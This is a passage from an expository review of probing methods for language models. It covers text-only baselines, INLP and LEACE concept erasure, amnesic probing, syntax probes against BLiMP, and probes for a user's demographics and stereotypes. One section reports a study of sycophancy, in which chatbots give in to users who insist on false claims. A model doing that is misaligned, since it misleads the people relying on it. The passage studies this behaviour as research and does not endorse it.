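| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |

The claim that Llama-2 represents geography holds up well for the world and the United States. For New York City, the larger model's score is inside the text-only floor's 95% confidence interval (0.29 to 0.37), and the smaller model's is below it. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might form a spatial model of the city, but better use of borough names and street numbers could also explain their scores. The scores don't rule out a spatial model either. Garg set the floor using the best of several classifiers, some of them nonlinear, while the published probes were linear.

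The Othello probes use a small GPT-style model that Li and colleagues trained on the moves of Othello games. Placing a disc flips any opposing discs caught in a line between it and another of the player's discs, so tracking the board requires more than remembering who played where. Garg's richest floor uses the board as it would look if no disc ever flipped. The ceiling is exactly 1 because the moves determine the board.

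| Labels for each square | Probe | Floor | Probe accuracy | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | linear | 0.80 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
| Black, white or empty | nonlinear | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 |
| Mine, theirs or empty | linear | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.92 |

A linear probe recovers nearly everything that the flips add when discs are labelled by whether they belong to the player about to move ("mine"), but none of it when they are labelled black or white. "Mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, so finding a disc's colour requires combining whether it is "mine" with whose turn it is. A linear probe generally cannot combine two such facts, as in the earlier example with two random bits, but a nonlinear probe can. The linear probe's failure on black and white therefore reflects how the model encodes the board and isn't evidence that the model ignores flips.

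The −0.30 makes the linear probe look worse than it is, because the floor came from a nonlinear classifier. In a conditional test that used only linear classifiers, adding the hidden states to the no-flip features changed accuracy by −0.001 for black and white and by 0.18 for mine and theirs. The floor also depends on which features the researcher includes. When Garg limited it to the square's position and the move number, the nonlinear probe's *U* on black and white rose from 0.45 to 0.72.

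Marks and Tegmark reported that a single direction in the hidden states separates true statements from false ones. Garg's text classifier did little better than chance on most of their datasets, but it scored 0.99 on statements that one number is larger than another and 0.97 on statements that one is smaller, presumably because a statement with a big number before "is larger than" is usually true. High accuracy from a probe trained and tested on those two datasets is therefore weak evidence that the hidden states represent truth.

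Training on one dataset and testing on another is harder, because wording that predicts the label in the first may not predict it in the second. The table gives accuracy for the text classifier and for the published probes on two sizes of Llama-2.

| Trained on | Tested on | Floor | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
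| cities and negated cities | negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| cities | negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| "larger than" | "smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

Garg concludes that truth probes that transfer between datasets detect much more than wording. The first two rows are strong evidence for this, but the last two are much less favorable. The smaller model's probe was wrong on 93% of the "smaller than" statements, almost as consistently as the text classifier. It had probably learned something like "the first number is bigger", which goes with true statements in one dataset and false ones in the other. The successful probes had trained on pairs of datasets in which such cues have opposite relationships to truth. Much of their success seems to come from that design, which a researcher can use without calculating a floor.

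### Text-only baselines in other 2026 studies

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, also constructed data with misleading wording. They probed four decoder-only models for what a user's request requires, using three yes-or-no labels: whether it needs outside information, whether it needs processing such as arithmetic, and whether it changes something in the world, such as a booking. A prediction counted as correct only if all three labels were right. On ordinary requests, the probes on Llama 3.1 8B scored 94.02%, while three text-only baselines scored between 83.26% and 85.98%. One baseline used sentence embeddings from a separate model, and the other two used word or character counts.

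The researchers then tested 220 requests with misleading cues. One request stated that a report called "Current Stock" listed 44 USB-C cables and asked how many it listed. The title suggests a need for live inventory data, but the request already contains the answer. The probes scored 60.45% on this set, compared with 35.91% to 38.64% for the baselines, so they must have used something beyond the cues that the baselines used. But the probes' accuracy fell by 34 points, which suggests that they also relied considerably on such cues.

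The probe's advantage over the best baseline also varied by label. On requests designed to mislead about changes in the world, the probe got that label right for 71 of 73, and the best baseline for 58. On requests designed to mislead about outside information, the probe got 56 of 77 right, and the best baseline 50. The annotation rules made the label for changes in the world depend on the explicit verbs in the request, so "find a hotel" does not count as a change even if the user will obviously want to book one. The probe therefore did best on the label most closely tied to wording, although applying that label correctly still requires working out which words matter.

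Wording is a more obvious problem in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (Raimondi and Gabbrielli, 2026). The study probed four models for a question's level in Bloom's taxonomy, an educational scheme with six levels from "remember" to "create". Questions at the lowest level often contain "define" or "list", and those at the highest often contain "design". A classifier using TF-IDF features scored 73% and one using sentence embeddings scored 62%, compared with about 90% for the probes and 16.7% for guessing.

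Raimondi and Gabbrielli argue that the remaining gap reflects structure beyond surface wording, because the probes mostly confused neighboring levels while the text classifiers' mistakes were more scattered. But the probes also confused "apply" with "create", which are not neighbors. The researchers suspected that this was because both kinds of question often give instructions, which looks like an effect of phrasing. Their check on question length is also weak support for the claim that length was balanced, since the differences in length between levels narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.053).

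The table compares these results with the emotion probes, using the best text-only baseline in each case. *U* is calculated from the published accuracies with the ceiling set to 100%.

| Property | Text only (%) | Probe (%) | Lead (points) | *U* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 54.6 | 63.6 | 9.0 | 0.20 |
| Level in Bloom's taxonomy | 73 | 90 | 17 | 0.63 |
| Requirements, ordinary requests | 86.0 | 94.0 | 8.0 | 0.57 |
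| Requirements, misleading requests | 38.6 | 60.5 | 21.8 | 0.36 |

The lead and *U* can rank results differently. The probe's lead over the text baseline is almost three times as large on the misleading requests as on the ordinary ones, but *U* is lower because the baseline left far more room for improvement. Reporting all three scores avoids a choice between the two measures.

The probes' smallest leads over text classifiers come from a study of sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with a user even when the user is wrong. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) uses conversations in which a model corrects a false claim or questions an opinion and the user then objects. The probes used the hidden state at the end of the model's next reply to predict whether the model had given in. The table shows the AUC of the probes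 and of a TF-IDF classifier trained on the text of the replies.

| Model | What the user asserts | Word counts | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | a false claim | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 3 12B | an opinion | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | a false claim | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | an opinion | 0.84 | 0.92 |

Baez and colleagues had already balanced the average length of the conversations, but this did not control for phrases such as "You are absolutely right", which appear in replies that give in. The probe reads the hidden state after the model has written the reply, and the label describes what that reply says. With only about 100 test conversations in each trial, the differences on Gemma are too small to mean much. The difference of 0.08 for opinions on Llama is better evidence that the hidden states contain information that word counts don't capture.

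The researchers base their main conclusion on how well probes transfer between the two kinds of sycophancy. On Llama, a probe trained on false claims had an AUC of only 0.61 on opinions, so they concluded that the model represents the two differently. The low AUC could also arise because Llama uses different phrases when it gives in to false claims than when it gives in to opinions. Training a text classifier on one kind and testing it on the other, as Garg did for truth, would help separate these explanations.

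## Does the model use what the probe finds?

A probe can beat every text-only baseline and still detect information that does not affect the model's predictions. A property is "decodable" if a probe can recover it from the hidden states, and "used" if the model's output would change were the property missing from them. Researchers test for use by altering the model's training data or its hidden states.

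### Properties the task did not need

In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained networks on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense could not help a network choose an answer. They built similar datasets for the grammatical number of the subject and of the object, and trained comparison networks on ordinary datasets of the same size.

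The table shows how accurately probes recovered each property from a recurrent network that averages its hidden states. Guessing would score 50%. In the last two columns, the network started training with random word vectors instead of pretrained ones.

| Property | Ordinary data | Property held constant | Ordinary data, random word vectors | Property held constant, random word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
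| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

Probes did about equally well whether or not the property could help with the task. The probes could not have memorized which verbs were past tense, because the key words in the test sentences never appeared in their training sentences. Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors, which the network passed along.

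Training a network only on past-tense sentences does not push it to encode tense or to discard it. A second experiment with artificial strings tested a property that did vary. The network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the *c* at well above chance, though less accurately when the hidden states were smaller. Networks with spare capacity seem to keep information that they do not need.

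These networks were older and smaller than BERT, but the result is enough to rule out the inference from "decodable" to "used".

### Removing a property by projection

If a model uses a property, removing it from the hidden states should make the model's predictions worse. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a way to remove it called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

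1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Subtract from every hidden state the part that lies along the probe's weight vector, so that the probe's output no longer depends on the hidden state.
3. Train a new probe on the altered hidden states, and repeat until a new probe does no better than always choosing the most common label.

For a property with two values, the probe has one weight vector *w*, and step 2 replaces each hidden state *h* with

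*h* − (*w*·*h* / ‖*w*‖²) *w*

where *w*·*h* is the probe's score and ‖*w*‖² is the squared length of *w*.

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers and the data consist of two nouns and two verbs. A support vector machine, a linear classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, gives the weights *w* = (2, 1). A positive score means "noun".

| Word | Hidden state | Score | After one projection |
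|---|---|---|---|
| Noun A | (2, 1) | 5 | (0, 0) |
| Noun B | (6, −1) | 11 | (1.6, −3.2) |
| Verb A | (−2, −1) | −5 | (0, 0) |
| Verb B | (−6, 1) | −11 | (−1.6, 3.2) |

For noun B, the score is 2 × 6 + 1 × (−1) = 11, and the squared length of *w* is 2² + 1² = 5. We therefore subtract 11/5 × (2, 1) = (4.4, 2.2), which leaves (1.6, −3.2). The old probe's score for noun B is now 2 × 1.6 − 3.2 = 0, as it is for every word.

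After one projection, a new probe with weights (1, −2) can still tell noun B from verb B. Projecting out that direction too turns all four hidden states into (0, 0), so no probe can recover the part of speech, but all other information is also lost. Real hidden states have hundreds of dimensions, so a few projections remove less of the other information.

The method removes only what linear probes can find. Ravfogel and colleagues applied 35 rounds of it to word vectors from which a linear classifier could perfectly distinguish male-associated from female-associated words. The linear classifier's accuracy fell to 49.3%, but an MLP's accuracy was still 85.0%.

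### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used INLP to test which properties BERT-base uses to predict words. They removed a property's directions from the final hidden states, passed the result to BERT's word-prediction layer, and measured the loss in accuracy. Any large edit might hurt a model, so they also removed the same number of random directions as a control.

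The table gives the results when BERT's input included the word it had to predict. Before any removal, it predicted about 94% of words correctly. The last column is the accuracy after removing random directions minus the accuracy after removing the property.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random removal | Word accuracy, property removed | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
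| Dependency labels | 76.0 | 738 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 44.2 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 27.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 | 133 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 9.4 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 93.8 | 94.2 | −0.5 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 93.9 | 94.3 | −0.5 |

Phrase boundaries are the clearest example of information that a probe can decode but the model does not use, at least at this point in the network. Probes found the boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always choosing the more common label, but removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have already used it in earlier layers and no longer need it.

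They also report that probe accuracy did not correlate with a property's importance (a Spearman correlation of about 0.09 in absolute value, *p* = 0.87). This evidence is limited because it covers only six properties and the importance ranking ignores the random control. Dependency labels rank as the most important property, but removing them took 738 of 768 dimensions, and removing that many at random was almost as harmful. If we instead rank the properties by the loss beyond that from random removal, the correlation with probe accuracy rises to about 0.58, though six properties are too few to establish that correlation either.

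The researchers repeated the experiment with the target word masked, so that BERT had to predict it from context. Accuracy started at 57%. It fell to 33% when they removed information about the 12 parts of speech, and to 55% when they removed random directions instead. For dependency labels, accuracy was 4.67% whether they removed the label information or random directions, so this test provides no evidence that BERT uses those labels.

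The loss of part-of-speech information affected some words much more than others. Accuracy on masked conjunctions fell from 78% to 4%, and on determiners from 82% to 17%, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. The model often predicted content words such as "rotate" and "say" in place of function words such as "and" and "of".

Part of speech also mattered most at a different depth than probing might suggest. With the words visible, probes recovered it from every layer with over 80% accuracy, but removing it did the most harm at layer 11, where performance fell by 41 points. The model may still use the information in early layers, because it largely recovered part of speech after the researchers removed it from one of the first seven. Probes on later layers then lost only 6 to 13 points, compared with 17 to 46 after removal from the upper layers.

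### Does removal damage other features?

In the worked example, the first number alone separates the nouns from the verbs. But the probe also gives weight to the second number, because this moves the boundary slightly farther from the nearest words (2.24 units away instead of 2). One projection therefore changes noun B's second number from −1 to −3.2 and verb A's from −1 to 0. If the second number encodes something else the model needs, such as whether the word is plural, the model's predictions could get worse even if it never used part of speech.

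*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that a probe can use other features even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. If another feature matches the label among the examples nearest the boundary, a probe trained to maximize its distance from those examples will use that feature too. Projecting out the probe's direction, as INLP does in each round, then mixes the two features, and later rounds cannot undo this. With enough rounds, INLP can destroy all the information in the hidden states.

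Kumar and colleagues found the same problem in experiments on text classifiers. The more strongly the unwanted property correlated with the main task, the more main-task information INLP removed, until the classifier could only guess. They conclude that amnesic probing is flawed because it treats a drop in accuracy as evidence that the model was using the property.

Comparing with random directions does not answer this objection, because random directions are unlikely to line up with the correlated features. Elazar and colleagues addressed it better with a second check, in which they gave BERT the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its output layer. With the 12 parts of speech restored, accuracy rose from 62% to 97%, so most of what BERT had lost was probably part-of-speech information. With dependency labels restored, accuracy reached only 74%, which suggests removal had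 destroyed much else. Even the first result is not conclusive, because retraining could also have taught the output layer to work around some of the damage.

### Removing a property in one step

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) introduces a method that does not require training a probe. It relies on a theorem that every label has the same average hidden state if and only if no linear probe can predict the label better than it could by ignoring the hidden states. The theorem holds for any convex loss, including the one normally used to train linear probes.

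To see why equal averages are sufficient, suppose we replaced each hidden state with the average for its label. Because the loss is convex and the probe is linear, this could not increase the probe's average loss. If the averages are all equal, the replacements are identical and cannot help the probe predict the label, so the original hidden states cannot help it either.

LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the hidden states as little as possible:

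*r*(*h*) = *h* − *W*⁺*PW*(*h* − *μ*)

Here *μ* is the average hidden state. The matrix *W* rescales the data so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the directions that correlate with the label, and *W*⁺ undoes the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from *h*.

In the worked example, the nouns average (4, 0) and the verbs average (−4, 0). LEACE makes these changes:

| Word | Before | After LEACE |
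|---|---|---|
| Noun A | (2, 1) | (−2, 1) |
| Noun B | (6, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Verb A | (−2, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Verb B | (−6, 1) | (−2, 1) |

Both averages are now (0, 0), and the second number is unchanged. LEACE has replaced the first number with −2 times the second, which is the best linear guess of the first number from the second. Every hidden state moves by 4 units, so the average squared change is 16. Setting the first number to zero would also have made the averages equal, but with an average squared change of 20.

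*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) tested that simpler method, which removes the direction between the two averages. A single projection removed gender from word vectors about as well as 35 rounds of INLP, and changed the similarities between other words less.

The guarantee does not stop an MLP from recovering the property, or a linear probe from recovering it within a subgroup, such as nurses in a dataset covering many professions. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages do not always reduce AUC to chance. Suppose a linear probe gives one group scores of −1, −1 and 2, and gives everyone in the other group 0. Both groups average 0, but a member of the second group outscores a member of the first in two out of three comparisons.

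Belrose and colleagues repeated amnesic probing on BERT with 18 part-of-speech tags. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left probes performing better than chance. Removal with LEACE had little effect on word prediction before layer 8 and the largest effect at layer 11, whereas the effect with INLP peaked at layer 6. The choice of removal method can therefore change which layer appears to matter most.

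They also applied LEACE to decoder-only models, removing part-of-speech information from the input to every layer. They worked upward from the first layer, fitting each removal to hidden states that the earlier removals had changed. The table shows the average number of bits the models needed to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. The last column is for a predictor that uses only the frequency of each token.

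| Model | Unchanged | Random directions removed | Part of speech removed | Token frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

The researchers take this as strong evidence that these models rely heavily on part of speech. The comparison with random directions supports their conclusion, but the size of the effect is hard to interpret because Pythia 12B did worse after the removal than a predictor that ignores context. Removing only part-of-speech information should have left the model with information about which tokens are common, so the removal must have disrupted other things too.

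LEACE also doesn't fully answer Kumar and colleagues' objection. It avoids the damage caused by a probe's choice of boundary, as the example shows by leaving the second number unchanged. But if nouns were plural more often than verbs, their averages would differ on the second number too, and LEACE would have to remove that difference. A newer method, SPLINCE, preserves the hidden states' covariance with a label the researcher chooses, so it helps only if the researcher knows what to protect.

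Researchers can push hidden states along a probe's direction instead of removing it, as in work on steering chatbots with probes for user attributes. Belinkov describes an early experiment by Giulianelli and colleagues, who used a probe for subject–verb agreement to adjust a language model's hidden states. The model then did better on sentences that test agreement, so this probe had found something the model used.

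### Do better probe scores go with better grammar?

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared many models instead of altering one. If syntax probes measure the knowledge that models use, models with higher probe scores should make fewer grammatical errors. The paper tested this on 21 decoder-only models, 7 encoders and 4 encoder-decoder models, the largest with 8 billion parameters.

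The researchers measured grammatical performance on BLiMP, a collection of English minimal pairs (sentences that differ in one grammatical point). It has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, grouped into 13 phenomena. One pair contrasts "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" with "The prints of every vase aggravates Nina". A model gets the pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability. Encoders do not directly assign probabilities to sentences, so the researchers instead scored each sentence by how well the encoder predicts each word from the rest.

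They trained three linear syntax probes on the Penn Treebank:

- The structural probe, which predicts distances in the dependency tree.
- An orthogonal version of it, which rotates the hidden states and rescales each dimension.
- A head-word probe, which predicts the word that each word depends on.

Before training the probes, they subtracted each word's input vector from its hidden states to reduce the influence of the word's meaning. For most models, the structural and head-word probes scored highest in the first half of the network. T5 3B, an encoder-decoder model, scored low at most layers but recovered more than 70% of the links at layer 13. The researchers used each model's best layer for the comparison with BLiMP.

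A model with generally better hidden states might do well on both the probes and BLiMP even if the probes don't measure syntax. To check this, the researchers trained a control probe to predict how far apart two words are in GloVe, a set of context-free word vectors. They used only pairs with the same part of speech so the control would not pick up grammatical categories.

For each syntax probe, they then fitted

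BLiMP accuracy = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × probe score + error

with one data point per model, and fitted it again with the control probe's score as a second predictor. The table shows the results of the first version for BLiMP as a whole. Adjusted *R*² is *R*² with a correction for the number of predictors, which can make it slightly negative.

| Probe | *β*₁ | *p* | Adjusted *R*² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
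| Orthogonal structural | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

None of the probes significantly predicted overall accuracy. Nor did they predict accuracy on subject–verb agreement, where syntactic structure ought to matter.

Of the 13 phenomena, only anaphor agreement (choosing between "himself" and "herself", for example) had a significant relationship with any syntax probe. The structural probe explained 27% of the variation and the orthogonal version 36%. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this is a coincidence, partly because the control probe also predicted one phenomenon, irregular word forms, with an adjusted *R*² of 0.30. That comparison is not very convincing, because irregular forms such as "broken" depend largely on knowing individual words, so a probe for word vectors might well predict them. The control did not predict anaphor agreement, and the structural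 probe's result remained significant when the control was included (*p* = 0.040). A better reason for doubt is that nearly all the models scored above 93% on anaphor agreement, so the relationship rests on very small differences in score.

The researchers also looked at individual sentences in four difficult sets of pairs. They checked whether the structural probe found the critical link in each sentence and whether the model chose the right sentence from the pair. In "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina", the critical link is between "prints" and "aggravate", because a model that links the verb to "vase" would choose the wrong form. In three of the four sets, the two results matched only 40% to 60% of the time for most models.

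A match means that both succeeded or both failed, which will sometimes happen by chance. If the probe is right 60% of the time, the model is right 70% of the time, and the probe's success is unrelated to the model's, they will match in 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54% of cases. The observed rates are about what we would expect if finding the link had nothing to do with choosing the right sentence. Another test compared the structural probe's scores on sentences from pairs that a model got right and pairs it got wrong. Only 8 of the 67 sets had at least five models for which the probe scored significantly higher on the pairs the model got right.

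### Could the models still be using syntax?

A correlation across models does not test what happens inside any one of them. It therefore leaves open whether models use the representations that probes find, although Agarwal and colleagues argue that their negative result preempts this question. Suppose every model relied entirely on the tree that the structural probe recovers, but the models differed in how well they handled rare words. Those differences could determine their ranking on BLiMP, and probe scores would not predict it, even though removing the tree from any one of the models would ruin its grammar.

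The models' overall BLiMP scores also lie close together, between roughly 78% and 86%, which makes a relationship hard to detect with 32 models. For the structural probe, the published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for *β*₁ of about −0.04 to 0.30. At the upper end, a probe score 10 points higher would correspond to a BLiMP score 3 points higher, a large difference within an 8-point range. The study therefore rules out a strong relationship but not a moderate one. The sentence-level results are harder to dismiss because they compare outcomes within the same model and include sets on which accuracy varies widely.

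Perhaps the most important reply is that models may not use a parse tree at all. The probes test for trees that follow one convention, Universal Dependencies. In "The plays about art have alarmed Mitchell", that convention links "plays" to "alarmed", although "have" is the verb that agrees with "plays". Agarwal and colleagues had to exclude such sentences, which left 236 of the 1,000 pairs in one agreement set. A model could choose "have" correctly just by tracking whether the subject is plural, without representing either link. Giulianelli and colleagues' probe targeted this simpler information, which may be why changing the hidden states along the probe's direction improved the model's agreement.

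## What can probes read about people and social groups?

A probe for a writer's age needs labels from outside the text, because nobody can reliably tell age from a sentence as a linguist can tell whether its subject is plural. The source of the labels determines what the probe measures, so studies that label the same attribute from different sources may measure different things.

### What counts as a correct label?

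Suppose a 70-year-old man asks a chatbot about skateboarding, and the chatbot answers as though he were a teenager. A probe could target any of three things here.

If the probe is meant to predict the age group of the person who wrote the text, the correct label is the writer's real age group. Researchers usually get this from what writers report about themselves.

If the probe's target is how the model represents its user, the correct label is "teenager", and an accurate probe should reproduce the model's mistake about the man. No dataset contains this label, because it is a fact about the model. Researchers instead use the attribute a user stated, or one they assigned to an invented user, and then check whether the probe's output agrees with the model's behavior.

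If the target is the stereotypes that the model associates with groups, the label records whether a statement fits a stereotype, such as that skateboarders are young, rather than a fact about a person. These labels come from annotators or social research. Some probes have a simpler target, the group that a text mentions.

Success on the first target does not guarantee success on the second, because a model need not use everything that a probe can decode.

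### The writer's gender and age in encoders

*SocioProbe* (Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) probed the encoders RoBERTa and DeBERTa for the age and gender of people who wrote reviews and social media posts. The reviewers had reported their own age and gender, and the researchers left out those between 35 and 45 to keep the younger and older groups distinct. They averaged each text's last-layer hidden states and trained a small MLP on these averages.

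Gender was easiest to predict from Facebook posts by public figures, where the probe on RoBERTa-large had an F1 of 80.68. On posts by members of the US Congress, the F1 was 57.32. The researchers suggest that writing reveals less about its author in formal settings.

The two datasets were also unbalanced in opposite directions, with women writing 67% of the public figures' posts and men writing 75% of the Congress posts. If the F1 scores are averages over the two labels, always choosing the more common label would score about 40 on the first dataset and 43 on the second. The Congress probe therefore found some signal, but not much. The higher score may partly reflect subject matter. If the men and women in that dataset tended to have different professions, the probe could use the vocabulary of those professions to tell them apart.

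Lauscher and colleagues compared these results with a probe for whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, whose scores changed sharply with depth. For age and gender, the differences between layers were small relative to the variation between random starting points, so the signal seems to be spread through the network. Higher layers usually did somewhat better, but in one version of DeBERTa the lower layers often did better.

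Information about social attributes also takes more training text to appear. Lauscher and colleagues probed models of RoBERTa's type trained on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words, and RoBERTa-base itself, trained on about 30 billion. Average F1 rose by 2.61, 1.98 and 0.30 points over the first three steps, then by 8.56 points over the last. The score for acceptability climbed much earlier, and description length showed the same general trends. They conclude that models learn about social attributes more slowly than about syntax. However, the last step also changed the kind of text. The other models had trained on Wikipedia and self-published books, while RoBERTa's training text also included news and web pages, which are closer to reviews and posts.

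### Whom does a chatbot take its user to be?

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) wanted to show people what a chatbot assumes about them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, they probed Llama-2-Chat-13B, a decoder-only model tuned for conversation, for the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

The researchers could not find real conversations with suitable labels, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write 13,900 of them. Each conversation was between an assistant and an invented user with one assigned attribute. For a male user, the instructions included making the conversation reflect his gender. GPT-4 then tried to identify the attributes from the conversations. Its answers matched the assigned labels in 88% of conversations for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status.

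The researchers trained two kinds of linear probe:

- For a reading probe, they added the words "I think the age of this user is" (or another attribute) after the user's last message, and used the hidden state of the final token.
- For a control probe, they used the hidden state at the end of the user's last message, with nothing added. These probes were meant for controlling the model's answers and have no connection with control tasks.

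The table gives their accuracy at the best layer and the accuracy of a text-only baseline. Garg trained the baseline on the same collection of conversations in October 2026, using the frequencies of words, word pairs and short character sequences.

| Attribute | Groups | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 4 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 2 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
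| Education | 3 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 3 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the baseline's 95% confidence interval, and every control probe scores below the baseline. Garg used the published probe scores rather than retraining the probes, so the probes and the baseline may have been tested on different conversations, and gaps of a point or two mean little.

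Accuracy generally rose with depth, which Chen and colleagues took as evidence that their probes did not simply pick up the raw text. But the reading probe's accuracy would rise even if it picked up only which words the user wrote. This probe always uses the hidden state of the same final word, "is", whose input vector is identical in every conversation. Accuracy therefore has to start at chance, and it will rise as attention brings in information from earlier tokens.

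The baseline scored between 0.91 and 0.98 on the invented user's messages alone, so the cues are present without the assistant's replies. Garg also trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's. It scored 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status, and Garg concludes that part of the cue is the writing style of the model that generated the text. This is plausible for age and socioeconomic status, where a classifier trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations scored 0.93 and 0.97. For gender, that classifier scored 0.77, only 0.01 higher than the one trained on GPT-3.5's conversations. The gender scores may be low because Llama-2-Chat's conversations reveal gender less clearly.

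Llama-2-Chat may still have an internal estimate of its user, as Garg acknowledges. When the wording reveals the attribute this clearly, a probe's accuracy cannot show whether the model has such an estimate.

### What the steering results still show

Chen and colleagues also had evidence that does not depend on the probes' accuracy. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might vary with it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They had the model answer each question twice, adding a multiple of a probe's weight vector to the hidden states in layers 20 to 29 to push it towards one group for the first answer and a contrasting group for the second. GPT-4 then had to match the answers to the groups, with a 50% chance of being right by guessing.

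| Attribute | Success with control probes | Success with reading probes |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100% | 90% |
| Gender | 93% | 80% |
| Education | 100% | 87% |
| Socioeconomic status | 97% | 93% |

Some effects were hard to foresee. The chatbot suggested both direct and connecting flights when asked about transport to Hawaii. After the researchers pushed its hidden states towards low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

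The text-only baseline does not undermine these results, because matching a probe's accuracy doesn't explain why its direction changes the model's answers. The directions clearly influence what Llama-2-Chat writes, but it is less clear that the model's ordinary answers depend on its estimate of the user. A push towards "adolescent" could make the model write about subjects that come up in conversations with adolescents without changing its estimate of who is asking. Removing the direction would better test whether the model ordinarily relies on it. If it does, its answers to different kinds of user should become more alike.

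For all four attributes, the reading probes were more accurate than the control probes but worse at steering the model. As with amnesic probing, probe accuracy was a poor predictor of influence on the model's behavior.

### Stated and implied identity

In Chen and colleagues' data, the assigned attribute is correlated with the topics of conversation, so a probe can learn from its own labels that homework suggests an adolescent. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) separated the two by training linear probes only on short introductions, such as a user saying they are 16 years old. They included a "no information" label for introductions that revealed nothing, then applied the probes to longer conversations about food, drinks, hobbies and character traits.

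This is a much better design for studying what the model infers. The training examples contained no foods or hobbies, so the probe could not have learned from them to associate miso soup with being Asian. If it outputs "Asian" after a user mentions miso soup, the connection must have come from the language model.

The researchers built 14,000 conversations from templates and tested three decoder-only models, Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each conversation had an introduction and six further rounds. When the user did not state an identity and discussed neutral topics, the probe on Gemma predicted "Asian" in 7.4% of conversations. When the topics were stereotypically associated with Asian people, it did so in 98.8%. For the probe on Llama, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%.

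The models' answers provide some evidence that the probe had detected an assumption about the user rather than just a conversation about Asian food. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian topics, the researchers asked Llama for a story about the user attending a festival from their own culture, and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. When the researchers asked directly for the user's identity, however, the models named the stereotyped group no more than 2% of the time, so a study that relied on direct questions would have missed the effect.

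The researchers also tested conversations in which the user's stated identity conflicted with stereotypes about their interests, such as a user who introduces himself as a man and then discusses hobbies associated with women. Gemma was the most affected. For users who said they were white or non-binary, and for users whose interests were stereotypically Asian or Hispanic, the probe chose the stereotyped group in 56.4% to 74.2% of conversations and the stated group in 23.9% to 39.3%. On Llama, the probe chose the wrong gender in up to 38.6% of conversations.

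In neutral conversations, the age probes on Gemma and Llama drifted towards "child" although nothing suggested a child, so a probe trained on one-line introductions is not fully reliable six rounds into a conversation. The comparison with neutral conversations is therefore more informative than the raw percentages.

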